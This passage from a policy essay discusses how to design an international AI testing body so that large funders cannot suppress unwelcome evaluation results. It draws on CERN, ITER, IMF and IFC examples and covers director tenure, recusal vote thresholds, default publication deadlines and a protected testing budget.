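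Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to reject the science later, since it has agreed to every sentence. This might be worth copying for an annual report on AI risks. It would be a bad way to report test results, because a single government could hold up a sentence about a company from its own country until after the model's release.

At ITER and CERN, scientific committees only advise. ITER's *Governance* describes a science and technology committee whose members have outstanding technical qualifications, but the Council makes the decisions. CERN's committee elects its own members, including some from countries outside the organisation. Both committees deal mainly with what to build or study, and it is reasonable for funders to make the final decisions on those questions.

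CERN's convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available, and its Council doesn't vote on whether physicists have found a particle. An AI body could similarly let an expert panel advise on the programme and give the body's own testers the final say on findings. A panel that could only advise on findings would be too weak, since the board could ignore its advice and announce different findings.

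### A director who is hard to dismiss

An AI body could give its head of testing a single six-year term and allow dismissal only if an outside tribunal finds serious misconduct. Without this limit on dismissal, the large funder and one partner in the eleven-vote example could end that term early by simple majority, even the day after a bad result.

A large funder could instead focus on the appointment and get a sympathetic director for six years. If the appointment required a double majority, the funder would need to find three partners to support its candidate. The funder could also hint to the director at a good job after the term ends. A two-year ban on working for funders or AI companies would help, but it would put off many candidates, because these are the main employers of people who can do the work. A board can also make a director's position untenable without dismissing them, as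 happened with Ferretti, who resigned.

### Recusal of the home state

Recusal means that a member with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision. A large funder would have such a conflict if it were home to a company with a bad result and wanted to keep the result secret. Whether recusal works depends heavily on how the remaining votes count.

| Rule for publishing the result | Small funders it must win over |
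|---|---|
| Needs 8 of 11 votes | 0 |
| Needs 6 of 11 votes | 1 |
| Needs 6 of 11 votes, large funder recused | 1 |
| Needs 4 of the other 6 votes, large funder recused | 3 |
| Automatic unless 6 of 11 votes stop it | 1 |
| Automatic unless 4 of the other 6 votes stop it, large funder recused | 4 |

If the threshold stays at six of eleven votes, recusing the large funder changes nothing, because its absence has the same effect as a vote against. For recusal to work, the founders also have to remove its five votes from the total. Combining this with automatic publication raises the number of allies the funder needs to block publication from one to four.

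The large funder could still win those allies by offering something else, such as support for their own projects. It could also dispute what counts as a home state, since a company may have its headquarters in one country, its data centres in another and the government of a third as a shareholder. A broad definition might exclude most of the board, while a narrow one would encourage companies to move their registered office. Governments with a competing national champion should also recuse themselves, though they will argue that they are only customers.

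### Publication by default

The body could publish every result within 60 days of finishing a test, without anyone's approval. The developer and its government could add a reply, as the IMF's managers do. If a detail would help attackers, a panel of security-cleared experts from other countries could withhold it for up to a year at a time. The body would always publish the test's existence, the overall result and the name of whoever requested the cut.

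Deadlines matter because delaying a finding can have much the same effect as suppressing it. ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) says the IFC's board held back a damning report on a rubber company in Liberia for more than a year. An evaluation result for an AI model could be useless after a delay that long.

The large funder could get around the rule by classifying the information under its own secrecy laws. Testers who are its citizens or hold its security clearances might then face prosecution for publishing. Using testers from several countries reduces this risk, but only if the funder lets them see the model. The funder could also press for changes before the report is final. ICIJ saw an earlier draft of the Cambodian investigation that described the lenders' problems in far more detail than the version the board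 received. ICIJ doesn't say why the text changed. Keeping dated drafts and letting an outside auditor compare them would at least make it possible to find out why a report changed.

### Money that outlasts a bad result

The IMF's evaluation office prepares its own budget, but the Executive Board has to approve it every year. An AI body could fix its testing budget for five years, so that funders couldn't cut it after an unwelcome finding. If testing costs $20 million of the $110 million a year, the founders would commit $100 million at the start. They could also require that testing be funded first from whatever money arrives.

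A large funder could respond by withholding its payment and blaming its legislature. As in the earlier example, that would leave $20 million for projects. The testing programme's first claim on the money would keep it running but use up the full amount, so safety research would stop. The small funders might then press the testers to be more accommodating without the large funder having to say anything.

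A reserve of $20 million would pay for a year of testing and leave the small funders' project money for research. It would take five years to build at $4 million a year. The founding agreement should say that a departing member gets none of the reserve back, and that spending it on anything other than testing requires a double majority. Otherwise the large funder could take back its share when it leaves, or join with another member in a quiet year and vote to spend the reserve on something popular.

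The reserve couldn't replace unreleased models, however, if the large funder's companies stopped supplying them when it left.
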